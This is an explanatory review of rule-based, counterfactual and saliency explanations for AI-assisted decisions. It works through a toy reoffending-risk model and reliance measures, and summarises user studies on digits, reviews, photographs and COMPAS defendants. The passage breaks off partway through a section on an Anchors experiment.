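# Rule-Based, Counterfactual and Saliency Explanations in High-Stakes Decisions

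## Three kinds of explanation and how they are tested

In AI-assisted decision-making, a model gives a prediction or a recommendation and a person makes the decision. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed over 100 papers on the subject in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*. They explain that developers keep a person in charge in fields such as healthcare, finance and criminal justice because full automation raises safety, ethical and legal concerns.

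The decision-maker is the person who receives the system's advice and decides, such as a judge, a fraud analyst or an admissions officer. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, such as a defendant, a cardholder or an applicant. They may want different things from an explanation. A judge needs to know whether to believe the advice in this case. A defendant may want to know whether the system treats other people the same way, or whether he has what researchers call recourse, meaning something he could do to get a different result.

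Three kinds of explanation are common. A rule-based explanation is an if-then condition under which the system always, or nearly always, gives the same prediction. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the case that would have changed the prediction. A saliency explanation shows how much each part of the input influenced the prediction, as a heatmap for an image or, for tabular data, as a bar chart with one bar per feature.

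Researchers have tested these explanations in decisions about reoffending, fraud, loans and university admissions, and in image classification, where a participant might check whether a model has named an animal correctly. Misnaming an animal usually harms nobody, unlike an error about a defendant, which can keep someone in jail. Researchers do not yet know whether this difference in stakes changes how people respond to explanations, or whether other differences between the tasks matter more.

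### An invented defendant

A toy model makes the three methods easier to follow. It scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from two inputs, age and the number of earlier convictions ("priors"):

score = 10 + 4 × priors − (age − 18)

The system labels anyone who scores 20 or more "high risk". The defendant is 22 years old and has 4 priors, so he scores 10 + 16 − 4 = 22 and receives the high-risk label. The average defendant is 33, has 2 priors and scores 3.

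Anyone can read this formula, but many real models are too complex to read. Explanation methods therefore often treat the model as a black box, feeding it altered versions of the case and recording how the output changes.

### Rules

The best-known method for producing rules is Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). An anchor is a rule that names a few features of the case which, when held fixed, keep the prediction almost always the same even if the other features change.

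Let f be the model, x the case to explain, and A a set of conditions that x meets. The method generates artificial cases z that also meet A, and fills in their other features from a reference distribution D (for tables, it samples rows from real data). The precision of the rule is

prec(A) = E[ 1{f(z) = f(x)} ], with z drawn from D(z | A)

Here E means the average over the generated cases, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. Precision is therefore the share of cases meeting the rule that get the same prediction as x. Coverage is the share of all cases to which the rule applies:

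cov(A) = E[ A(z) ], with z drawn from D

where A(z) equals 1 if z meets every condition and 0 otherwise. The method looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. The search starts from an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and adds one condition at a time. At each round it keeps the ten most precise candidates and draws extra samples only where it cannot yet tell candidates apart.

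For the invented defendant, the search might start with the rule "4 or more priors". This is too broad, because a 40-year-old with 4 priors scores only 4. If 60 of every 100 generated cases with 4 or more priors are high risk, the rule's precision is 0.60. Adding "age 24 or less" raises the precision to 1, because the lowest possible score under both conditions is 10 + 16 − 6 = 20. If 8 of every 100 defendants meet both conditions, the coverage is 0.08.

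Rules from real data can be just as short. In a model of rearrest after prison, one anchor for a prediction of no rearrest was "no priors, no prison violations and a crime not against property". A credit score of 649 or below was enough for a loan model to predict a bad loan. Rules for close calls are longer and narrower. When a model gave a man a 57% probability of earning over $50,000, his anchor needed nine conditions and so applied to hardly anyone else.

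A reader may also take "if" in an Anchors rule to mean "always", which Anchors does not guarantee. In *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022) tested rules against every combination of feature values and found that about 87% of the Anchors rules had at least one exception. This test is stricter than Anchors' own, which tolerates 5% exceptions and samples from realistic cases. Still, a judge who reads such a rule as a guarantee will sometimes be wrong.

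### Counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) turned the search for a counterfactual into a minimisation problem. The search looks for an altered case x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ, of λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original case, f the model, y′ the output that the person would have preferred, and d a measure of distance between two cases. The squared term is the prediction loss, which falls to zero once the altered case gets the preferred output. The number λ sets how heavily that loss weighs against distance. In practice the program solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′.

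Three years of age and three convictions are not comparable amounts, so the paper scales each feature before adding up the differences:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The index k runs over the features, and xₖ and x′ₖ are the values of feature k in the original and the altered case. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the distances between each person's value of feature k and the median value of that feature in the data. A change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute differences also favours solutions that are easier to explain because they change few features.

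For the defendant, let f equal 1 for high risk and 0 for low risk, and let y′ be 0. With 3 priors he would have scored 18. At age 25 he would have scored 19, but at 24 he would have scored exactly 20 and still been labelled high risk. Having 3 priors or being 25 would each bring the prediction loss to zero, so the choice between them depends on distance. Suppose the median absolute deviation is 1 for priors and 6 for age. Removing one prior is then a distance of 1 and adding three years is a distance of 0.5, so age 25 is the nearest counterfactual. Repeated searches from different starting points can return both.

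The defendant can act on neither. He cannot undo a conviction, and he will not turn 25 for three years, long after the court has ruled. The 2017 paper acknowledges that a counterfactual may rest on correct facts that the person cannot change, and it recommends offering several different ones. That helps a loan applicant who could borrow less instead of earning more, but it does not help this defendant, because the model has only two inputs and he controls neither. Later systems let the designer rule out implausible changes. Geng and colleagues give the examples that gender must stay fixed and that age may only rise, but these rules would still allow "be 25". The counterfactual may be more useful to the judge, who learns that the label depends on a three-year difference in age.

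### Saliency: attributions and heatmaps

In tables, saliency usually takes the form of additive attribution, which splits a prediction into a starting value and one amount per feature:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here f(x) is the model's score for the case, φ₀ is the score of a baseline case such as the average person, m is the number of features, and each φ after φ₀ is the amount credited to one feature. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) calculates these amounts with a formula from cooperative game theory. As *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) describes, SHAP starts from the baseline, switches the features one by one to their actual values, and records how far each switch moves the prediction. It averages the results over every possible order of switching, or over a sample of orders when there are too many features to try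 them all.

The defendant's age and priors can be changed in only two orders. Starting from the average score of 3, changing age from 33 to 22 adds 11 points, and then changing priors from 2 to 4 adds 8. The reverse order gives the same contributions because the formula has no interaction between age and priors. The attribution is therefore age +11 and priors +8, and 3 + 11 + 8 gives the score of 22. When features interact, their contributions depend on the order, and averaging over the orders hides this.

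LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) produces a similar chart by a different method. It generates altered copies of the case and fits a simple linear model to the predictions for those copies, counting the closest copies most. The linear model's weights are the explanation. The invented score is already linear, so LIME would recover its weights of plus 4 points for each prior and minus 1 point for each year of age. With a curved model, the fit is only approximate, and the reader cannot see how far from the original case it still holds. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrated this problem with a person whom a model predicted to earn $50,000 or less. It compared a LIME chart with a one-condition rule, "no education beyond high school". Unlike the chart, the rule shows which other people it applies to.

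Images call for another technique. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. A late layer produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Let Mₖ(i, j) be the value of map k at row i and column j, Z the number of positions in a map, and s the network's score for a class such as "dog". Grad-CAM first gives every map a weight:

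αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂s/∂Mₖ(i, j)

The derivative ∂s/∂Mₖ(i, j) measures how much the "dog" score would rise if the value at that position rose slightly, and αₖ averages this over the whole map. The heatmap H is the weighted sum of the maps with negative values set to zero:

H(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Mₖ(i, j))

The program then stretches H to the size of the image and overlays it in colour, so the bright regions are those that raised the score for "dog".

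A heatmap cannot show the defendant's two numbers, because they have no spatial layout. His chart shows signed amounts, +11 and +8, that add up to a score, while a Grad-CAM image shows locations and gives no total. User studies of heatmaps on photographs and of bars beside a defendant's record both test "saliency", but their participants look at very different things.

### Explaining a score and explaining a decision

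The three explanations of the defendant's label are all accurate, and they contain different information.

| Explanation | For this defendant | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 4 or more priors and age 24 or less: high risk | Who else gets this label? |
| Counterfactual | With 3 priors, or at age 25: low risk | What would have changed the label? |
| Attribution | Age +11, priors +8 | Why is the score above average? |

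Geng and colleagues proved that, for every counterfactual, a rule without exceptions must include at least one of the features the counterfactual changes. The defendant has one counterfactual that changes only priors and another that changes only age, so his rule must include both. If it included only priors, it would also apply to a 25-year-old with 4 priors, whom the system rates low.

Geng and colleagues also argue that counterfactuals can mislead in high-stakes decisions. In their example, a man is told that he would have obtained life insurance if he did not smoke, but his friend smokes and is insured. He is likely to feel cheated, whereas a rule would show him that everyone with his smoking habit and blood pressure is refused. The argument holds for consistency but not necessarily for fairness, because a system can apply an unjust rule to everyone alike.

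Unlike the other two kinds of explanation, attribution explains the score, while the label depends on both the score and the threshold. Suppose the court lowers the threshold from 20 to 10. The defendant still scores 22, and the bars on the judge's screen still show attributions of +11 and +8. Giving him the average age (score 11) or the average number of priors (score 14) would have made him low risk at the old threshold, but neither change is enough at the new one.

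Fernández-Loría and colleagues built a more extreme case from three yes-or-no features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, all equal to 1. The score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, and the system acts when the score is at least 1. The Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10, so A₃ has the largest attribution. Yet A₃ never affects the decision, because it adds to the score only when A₁ or A₂ is 1, and either of those alone is enough to reach the threshold.

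Computing the attributions for the decision instead of the score correctly removes A₃ in the same example, but it does not show whether one feature or both would have to change to alter the decision. The attributions for A₁, A₂ and A₃ become 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A second system, which acts only if A₁ and A₂ are both present, has exactly the same attributions. Changing either feature is enough to change its decision, while in the original system both would have to change.

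For this reason, Fernández-Loría and colleagues prefer to explain a decision with a set of features that changes the decision when all of them are set to default values, such as the population average, but not when only some of them are. At the lowered threshold of 10, age and priors together are the defendant's only such set. These examples are synthetic and the paper advocates the counterfactual method, so they show that attributions can mislead people about decisions, but only experiments can measure how often this happens.

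### Measuring what people do with an explanation

Some experiments test whether people can predict a model's output. In the Anchors user study, 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course saw one or two explanations and then predicted the model's output on new cases. They could also answer "I don't know". On the rearrest data, after two explanations, 95.8% of the guesses were right with anchors and 72.9% with LIME. After one explanation, the figures were nearly equal, at 97.8% and 98.1%, but students guessed on only 24.6% of cases with anchors, compared with 55.4% with LIME. The students seem to have learned from anchors when not to guess. The study did not test decisions about people, and someone who can predict a model may still be unable to tell when it is wrong.

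Experiments on decisions need other measures. In most of them, the participant decides, sees the AI's advice and may then revise the decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They found this sequence in 20 of the studies.

An invented example shows what each measure captures. Participants judge 100 cases, each with two possible answers. The AI is right in 70 and wrong in 30.

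- In 45 cases the participant and the AI are both right at first, and the answer stays.
- In 25 cases the participant is wrong and the AI is right. The participant switches in 15 and refuses in 10.
- In 20 cases the participant is right and the AI is wrong. The participant stands firm in 14 and gives way in 6.
- In 10 cases both are wrong, and the answer stays.

A second group sees the same advice with an explanation and is more willing to follow it. The group switches to the advice in 20 of the 25 cases where it is right, but keeps its own answer in only 9 of the 20 cases where the advice is wrong.

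| Measure | Definition | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Final answers that are right | 74% | 74% |
| Agreement | Final answers that match the AI | 76% | 86% |
| Overreliance | Wrong advice that people followed | 16 of 30 (53%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Underreliance | Right advice that people rejected | 10 of 70 (14%) | 5 of 70 (7%) |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice after a wrong first answer | 15 of 25 (60%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
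| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept against wrong advice | 14 of 20 (70%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

The explanation did not change overall accuracy because it corrected one kind of error but caused an equal number of another. It did make people agree with the AI more often, which a developer might count as success. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that agreement alone reveals little about accuracy. If the AI is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7% of cases, their final accuracy can lie anywhere between 33.3% and 100%.

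The two ratios at the bottom of the table come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. In their notation, summed over all cases i:

relative AI reliance = Σ CAIRᵢ / Σ CAᵢ

relative self-reliance = Σ CSRᵢ / Σ IAᵢ

CAᵢ is 1 when the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and CAIRᵢ ("correct AI reliance") is 1 when the person then adopted that advice. IAᵢ is 1 when the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and CSRᵢ ("correct self-reliance") is 1 when the person then kept the right answer. Each variable is 0 otherwise.

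Both ratios leave out the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when the person's first answer matches the advice, nobody can infer whether the person relied on the AI. In the invented data, 10 of the 16 wrong recommendations that the first group "followed" were errors the participants had already made alone. Schemmer and colleagues count only the other 6 as overreliance, and they see an ethical difference between an error the AI caused and one the person would have made anyway. By that count, the explanation nearly doubled the number of errors the AI caused, from 6 to 11.

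Real experiments show similar trade-offs. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations did. They also led to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation did, by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. Overall appropriate reliance averages over right and wrong advice, so it can improve while people get no better at catching errors.

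Researchers have not settled on one definition of appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person with AI advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The first invented group meets this definition because it scored 74% with advice, compared with 65% without it and 70% for the AI alone. The second group also meets it, despite making 11 new errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead compares how often a person relies on the AI with how often a rational decision-maker would, given the chances that the AI and the human are right. Under this framework, a person can be right to follow advice that turns out to be wrong if, at the time, the AI was more likely than the person to be correct. The framework also separates losses caused by relying on the AI too much or too little from losses caused by relying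 on it in the wrong cases.

The design of these experiments limits how widely their results apply. Researchers often show participants far more errors than the model would normally make. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that detected fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy, but selected 16 reviews so that its advice was wrong for half of them. This gives researchers enough errors to study, but makes the resulting accuracy and agreement poor guides to ordinary use. The participants are also rarely professionals. Raees and Papangelis found novices in 20 of the 22 studies they examined, and 7 studies used simulated AI advice instead of a working model.

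### Moral and legal stakes

Moral stakes are the harm or injustice that a wrong decision does to someone. For example, a court may jail a man who would not have reoffended, or release one who then harms someone. Legal stakes are the duties, rights and liabilities that the law attaches to a decision, sometimes including the decision subject's right to an explanation. The two often occur together, but either can be high while the other is low. A bank analyst who wrongly blocks a payment may leave a family unable to pay its rent without breaking any law. An official who misses a filing deadline may break the law without hurting anyone. An experiment can remind online participants of the moral stakes by showing them a real defendant's record, but they can only imagine those stakes because their answers do not affect the defendant, and they do not have a judge's legal duties.

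Lai and colleagues also list three ways besides stakes in which tasks differ: the expertise a task requires, how subjective the right answer is, and whether the AI emulates human judgement or discovers patterns that people may miss. Recognising a horse in a photograph is emulation, because people supply the correct labels and can usually check the answer by looking. Predicting reoffending is discovery, because the answer depends on what the defendant does after the decision, which cannot be determined from his file. A participant who sees a heatmap fall on the background instead of the horse has a reason to doubt the model, but a judge shown a bar of +11 for age would have no comparable check even if nothing were at stake.

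## Recognising digits and objects in images

Image recognition is a useful comparison for decisions about defendants and loan applicants because mistaking a handwritten 4 for a 9 in an online experiment harms nobody. If an explanation misleads people in a task like this, moral and legal stakes cannot be the cause.

### The digit experiment

In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) compared three styles of explanation with no explanation. They recruited about 900 people through Prolific, a website that pays study participants, and analysed answers from the 659 who passed two attention checks. Each person saw one handwritten digit and the AI's prediction, in most cases with an explanation, then decided which digit it was. The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of such images. The AI, a scaled-down version of the 2012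 convolutional network AlexNet, labelled about 99% of the MNIST test images correctly.

The three styles looked very different on the screen:

- Similar examples were three training images of the predicted digit that the network had processed in much the same way.
- Heatmaps came from Grad-CAM and used red for the regions that counted most towards the prediction.
- Captions were short sentences about the digit's shape, such as "it is represented as a straight line" for a 1.

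The captions are this study's nearest equivalent to a rule-based explanation, but they are not rules in the sense of Anchors. Cau and colleagues wrote descriptions of each digit and trained a second network to produce a suitable one from the classifier's internal features. They did not measure how often the classifier labels a straight line as a 1, so the captions have no known precision or coverage. The captions matched the classifier's prediction 99.95% of the time, which suggests that people learned little from them beyond the prediction itself. The researchers left counterfactuals to future work.

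To measure the AI's uncertainty about an image, the researchers ran the image through the network 100 times, each time switching off a random selection of the network's units. They then calculated the predictive entropy of the results:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the average probability that the network gave to digit k over the 100 runs. If every run gives all the probability to 7, H is 0. If the runs split the probability evenly between 4 and 9, H is log 2, or about 0.69. The AI counted as certain on images with low H and uncertain on images with high H. Participants did not see H.

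In a preliminary test, 30 people named the digits in 70 candidate images. An image counted as hard for humans if no more than 40% of them got it right. The researchers then chose 24 images, six for each combination of a certain or uncertain AI and an easy or hard digit. The AI was wrong about half of the 24, far more often than it would be in ordinary use.

### Persuasive examples and misleading heatmaps

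Cau and colleagues analysed the answers with logistic regression, which estimates how each condition changes the odds of an outcome, meaning the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The table converts the published results into odds ratios, each of which divides the odds with one explanation style by the odds without an explanation. If 50% of people agreed with the AI without an explanation, an odds ratio of 3.8 would raise agreement to 79%, and a ratio of 0.29 would lower it to about 23%. A dash marks a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

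| Style | Agreement, AI certain | Agreement, AI uncertain | Accuracy, AI certain | Accuracy, AI uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | 3.8 (p = .006) | 3.7 (p = .008) | 0.22 (p = .002) | – |
| Heatmaps | 0.29 (p = .007) | 5.3 (p < .001) | – | – |
| Captions | – | – | 0.31 (p = .034) | – |

Similar examples raised agreement with the AI whether or not it was certain. When it was certain, they also made people less accurate, and the loss came from cases where its advice was wrong. In those cases, the odds of a right answer with similar examples were about an eighth of the odds without an explanation (a log-odds difference of −2.09, with a standard error of 0.50). Cau and colleagues attribute the persuasive effect to all three examples belonging to the predicted class. Three clear 4s beside an ambiguous numeral, for example, may make it look like a 4.

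Heatmaps made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was certain and more likely to agree when it was uncertain. The researchers could not explain this effect. It did not significantly change people's accuracy, probably because the researchers had made the AI wrong half the time at both levels of certainty. In ordinary use, a classifier's certain predictions are usually more reliable than its uncertain ones, so people who reacted this way would reject more good advice and accept more bad advice.

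Captions lowered accuracy when the AI was certain, but did not significantly change agreement compared with no explanation. Agreement averages over right and wrong advice, so people may have followed more of the wrong advice and less of the right advice, or they may have rejected wrong advice and then named another wrong digit. The published results do not show which happened. When the AI was uncertain, the initial regression suggested higher accuracy with captions (p = .048) and with similar examples (p = .015), but neither difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

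All these comparisons are somewhat uncertain because each explanation style had its own eight images, while the group without explanations saw images drawn from all 24. The result for similar examples with certain but wrong advice is therefore based on only two digits and roughly 40 people. If those two digits were unusually deceptive, their effect would be wrongly attributed to the examples. An earlier digit experiment by Kenny and colleagues (2021) makes the finding more credible, because similar examples also led its participants to see the AI's errors as less wrong than they were.

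Participants also answered only once, with the AI's prediction already on the screen. The study can therefore show the average effect of each explanation style, but not relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance, which require a first answer given without the AI.

Cau and colleagues caution that people can recognise digits without AI, and that reliance on it may differ in more complex decisions, such as trading shares or choosing a medical treatment. Participants did rank the image as the most useful information on the screen, ahead of the prediction and the explanation. But half of the images were hard digits, which most people had misread in a preliminary test. Of the 215 participants who felt very confident about a hard digit, 92 were wrong and so needed more help than they realised.

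The explanations were also a poor guide to the AI's uncertainty. When the AI was uncertain, participants who saw an explanation recognised this in only 22.2% of cases. They took about 210 seconds on average, compared with 103 seconds for people who saw no explanation, although an extra question about the AI's confidence may account for some of the difference.

### The same styles applied to reviews

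In a companion study, 665 people judged whether a Yelp review was good, average or bad. The AI, a convolutional network for text, was right about 78% of the time. The similar examples were three other reviews. LIME supplied the other two styles, which were highlighted words in the review and a list of influential words with their weights for each of the three classes. The word list is another form of saliency, although Cau and colleagues put it in the same category as the digit captions. The review study therefore has no equivalent of a rule.

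Highlighted words had the same reversed effect as heatmaps. They lowered agreement when the AI was certain (odds ratio 0.41, p = .039) and raised it when the AI was uncertain (odds ratio 5.1, p < .001). Because the effect also appeared with entirely different material, the heatmap result is less likely to be due to a few unusual digits.

Similar examples had a weaker effect with reviews than with digits. They raised agreement only when the AI was uncertain (2.8, p = .009), as did the word lists (2.7, p = .011). When the AI was certain about a review, similar examples made no significant difference compared with no explanation, although the paper's summary describes them as persuasive in both domains whether or not the AI was correct. None of the explanation styles significantly changed accuracy.

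In the digit task, the odds that people agreed with the AI were about 15 times higher when it was right than when it was wrong, but in the review task its correctness made no detectable difference (p = .853). People can check a predicted 7 against the numeral on the screen, but they can only infer how many stars a reviewer gave, which determined the correct answer for a review. Neither task had moral or legal stakes, so something else about the tasks must have caused this difference.

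### Heatmaps on photographs

A heatmap adds little to an image of a digit, because the digit fills most of the image, whereas photographs contain backgrounds and often several objects. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested heatmaps on two sets of photographs with 320 lay participants. One set came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, including many everyday objects, and the other showed 120 dog breeds. The AI was ResNet-34, a convolutional network that labels about 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

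Participants saw a photograph, the AI's label and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Some groups also saw a heatmap, and one group saw three similar photographs from the predicted class. The AI had labelled a third of the test images correctly and made ordinary errors on another third. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered very slightly to make the AI fail. The table gives the average accuracy of each group.

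| Shown with the label and photograph | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the classifier's score. The unrelated heatmap came from a separate program that highlights the most prominent object in any photograph. It served as a placebo because it contained no information about why the classifier assigned its label. On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of heatmap were not statistically significant.

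Heatmaps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often they occur in practice. An automatic system that accepted or rejected each ImageNet label by its confidence score was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the score were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8%. But the placebo group also did clearly better than the automatic system, so some of the benefit may have come from directing people's attention to the main object.

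A placebo heatmap can also make people perform worse. In an experiment described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), and apparently first published in 2022, 1,150 participants studied a classifier's predictions and then tried to predict its output on new images. Those shown uninformative heatmaps did worse than those shown no explanation. Participants had to learn how the classifier behaves, so attention to the wrong features could mislead them even if it helped them see the object.

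The similar photographs helped people with ImageNet but made them do worse with dogs. For example, when the AI mistook a bird for a lorikeet, three photographs of real lorikeets showed blue and orange markings that the bird lacked. With dogs, the examples often came from a breed almost identical to the right one, so lay participants could not see the difference. The digit study fits this pattern if the misread digits also resembled the examples of the wrong class. Similar examples seem to help people spot an error only when they can see how the examples differ from the image being judged.

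In a small follow-up on ImageNet, machine-learning researchers also did worse with heatmaps. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, while the six who used similar photographs averaged 76.7%. With so few people, this is only weak evidence about the difference between the two methods.

### Believing a wrong label

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) focused on whether people could use the explanation to tell right predictions from wrong ones. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, using convolutional networks and related image models. They hid the names of the predicted classes and used bird species that most people cannot identify, to stop participants relying on what they already knew.

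In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, they accepted 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones on birds, and 70.8% and 55.2% on ImageNet. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the study had no group without explanations, because participants would then have had nothing to judge. The heatmaps did little to help people reject errors, but without a comparison group, the study can't show that they caused people to accept errors.

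In a harder task, participants saw four possible predictions, each with its own heatmap, and chose the one they thought was right. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model had classified the bird correctly, but only 26.4% of the time when it had not, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Heatmaps may therefore help decision-makers least when the model is wrong, which is when they most need help.

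The same participants stated how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over the model with explanations. On average they asked for 6.2% higher accuracy for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2% for medium-risk uses such as a grocery checkout, and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as driving. People seem to value explanations more when an error could do more harm. But these were opinions about imagined uses, and the study did not test whether higher risk made anyone better at spotting a wrong prediction.

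### Why heatmap studies disagree

The mixed results above are typical. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and similar displays, 47 of which included a comparison without explanations. Of those 47, 55.3% reported a benefit, 29.8% reported a cost and 70.2% reported no effect in at least one comparison. These figures overlap because one study can report several results, and they don't measure the size of the effects. The quality of the evidence also varied, and only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance.

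Müller found that the task explained more of the disagreement than the heatmap method did. Some studies ask people to judge the AI, for example by checking whether it relies on an irrelevant feature. Heatmaps often help with this, especially when the AI is wrong, because they can show that it used the background or a caption. *VisionLogic* (2025) used a related test in which participants studied explanations and then predicted a model's output.

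In other studies, people judge the image themselves, which is closer to how a decision-maker uses advice. Müller found no convincing evidence that heatmaps help with simple images. The two studies that reported a benefit, including *HIVE*, compared heatmaps with chance, not with AI advice given without an explanation. When heatmaps did help people judge images, they helped only when the AI was right. They consistently helped teach people to distinguish similar categories, such as species, but that is training rather than advice on a particular case.

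Heatmaps did not help people more reliably with difficult images than with photographs of everyday objects, even in tasks that have serious consequences in real life. They did not help people estimate the age of a face, perhaps because people already knew where to look and did not know how many years a wrinkle adds. They also usually did not help experts classify medical images or sonar images of mines. In one medical study, heatmaps led experts to diagnose disease in some normal images.

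Müller suggests that many image tasks may lack the moral or legal relevance of university admissions, recidivism prediction or fraud detection. She also describes image classification as fairly objective, since people can check the AI's prediction without ambiguity. She leaves open whether these differences make explanations more or less useful. Image labels can be ambiguous, though. Among the medium-difficulty ImageNet photographs that people with similar examples got wrong, Nguyen and colleagues judged about 63% to have debatable labels.

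### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is an edited copy of the original that the classifier labels differently. Searching for the smallest change works less well with pixels than with a defendant's record, because the search can change thousands of pixels by amounts that nobody notices. The resulting image meets the formal definition of a counterfactual but explains nothing to the person looking at it. In the adversarial photographs used by Nguyen and colleagues, for example, no pixel value changed by more than 16 steps on a scale of 255, yet the classifier gave the wrong label.

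For this reason, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) sets out further requirements. People must be able to see and understand the change, and each counterfactual should ideally alter only one concept, such as whether a face is smiling. Together, the counterfactuals should reveal all the features that matter to the classifier. These aims can conflict, because a change that barely crosses the classifier's decision boundary may be too subtle to see, while a more obvious edit may alter several things at once. Counterfactuals for tabular data avoid this difficulty because they can state the change in words, such as "with 3 priors".

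The digit study, the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues and *HIVE* did not test counterfactual images, and Müller's review covered them only where a study also tested heatmaps. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), 24 participants explored counterfactual images based on photographs of birds. They could change an attribute of the bird and see the edited image, along with any new prediction from the model. The researchers had prepared these explanations in advance as mock-ups, so the study is better suited to learning how people use such a tool than to measuring how often it leads them to follow wrong advice.

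## Predicting reoffending with lay participants

Experiments on reoffending compare people's predictions about defendants with what official records later showed, so any weakness in those records affects the results.

### The COMPAS data

Researchers usually take the records from data that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016, when it investigated COMPAS for racial bias. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a tool that many US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. The data cover several thousand defendants and include whether each one reoffended within two years, which about 45% did.

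The number of defendants varies between studies because researchers clean the data differently. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) used 6,479 records, each listing the defendant's gender, age, race, number of priors, degree of charge, risk score and outcome. *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) kept 6,159 defendants, of whom 51.4% were African-American and 34% were white.

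The data suit experiments because the defendants are real, their outcomes are available and a lay participant can read a record in seconds. Alufaisan and colleagues also wanted a setting that would engage participants. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a third of US counties use such tools before trial. But they chose the task only as an example and stress that the tools have serious limitations in practice.

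The outcome label includes only offences that police and courts know about, so it misses people who reoffend without being caught. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will seem to reoffend more often even if both groups behave the same way. A participant who is scored as correctly predicting reoffending may only have predicted an arrest. An explanation could make people better at predicting arrests without making their judgements of defendants any fairer.

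Models predict even this label only moderately well. The one that Alufaisan and colleagues used was correct for 68% of defendants. The model in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.68, meaning it would score a defendant who reoffended above one who did not about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers added errors in the digit and photograph studies, but they do not need to here because the models already make many.

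### Anchors rules for defendants and incomes

Alufaisan and colleagues tested whether adding an Anchors rule to an AI's prediction improves people's decisions. They recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them into six groups of 50. Three groups predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. The other three used US census data to predict whether a person had a high or low income. For each task, one group worked without AI, one saw the AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with a rule.

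The AI that predicted reoffending was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. The AI that predicted income was a small neural network with 82% accuracy. Each participant judged 50 cases after 10 practice cases. Each of the two answers was correct in half the cases, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. After every case, participants rated their confidence and learned whether they were right.

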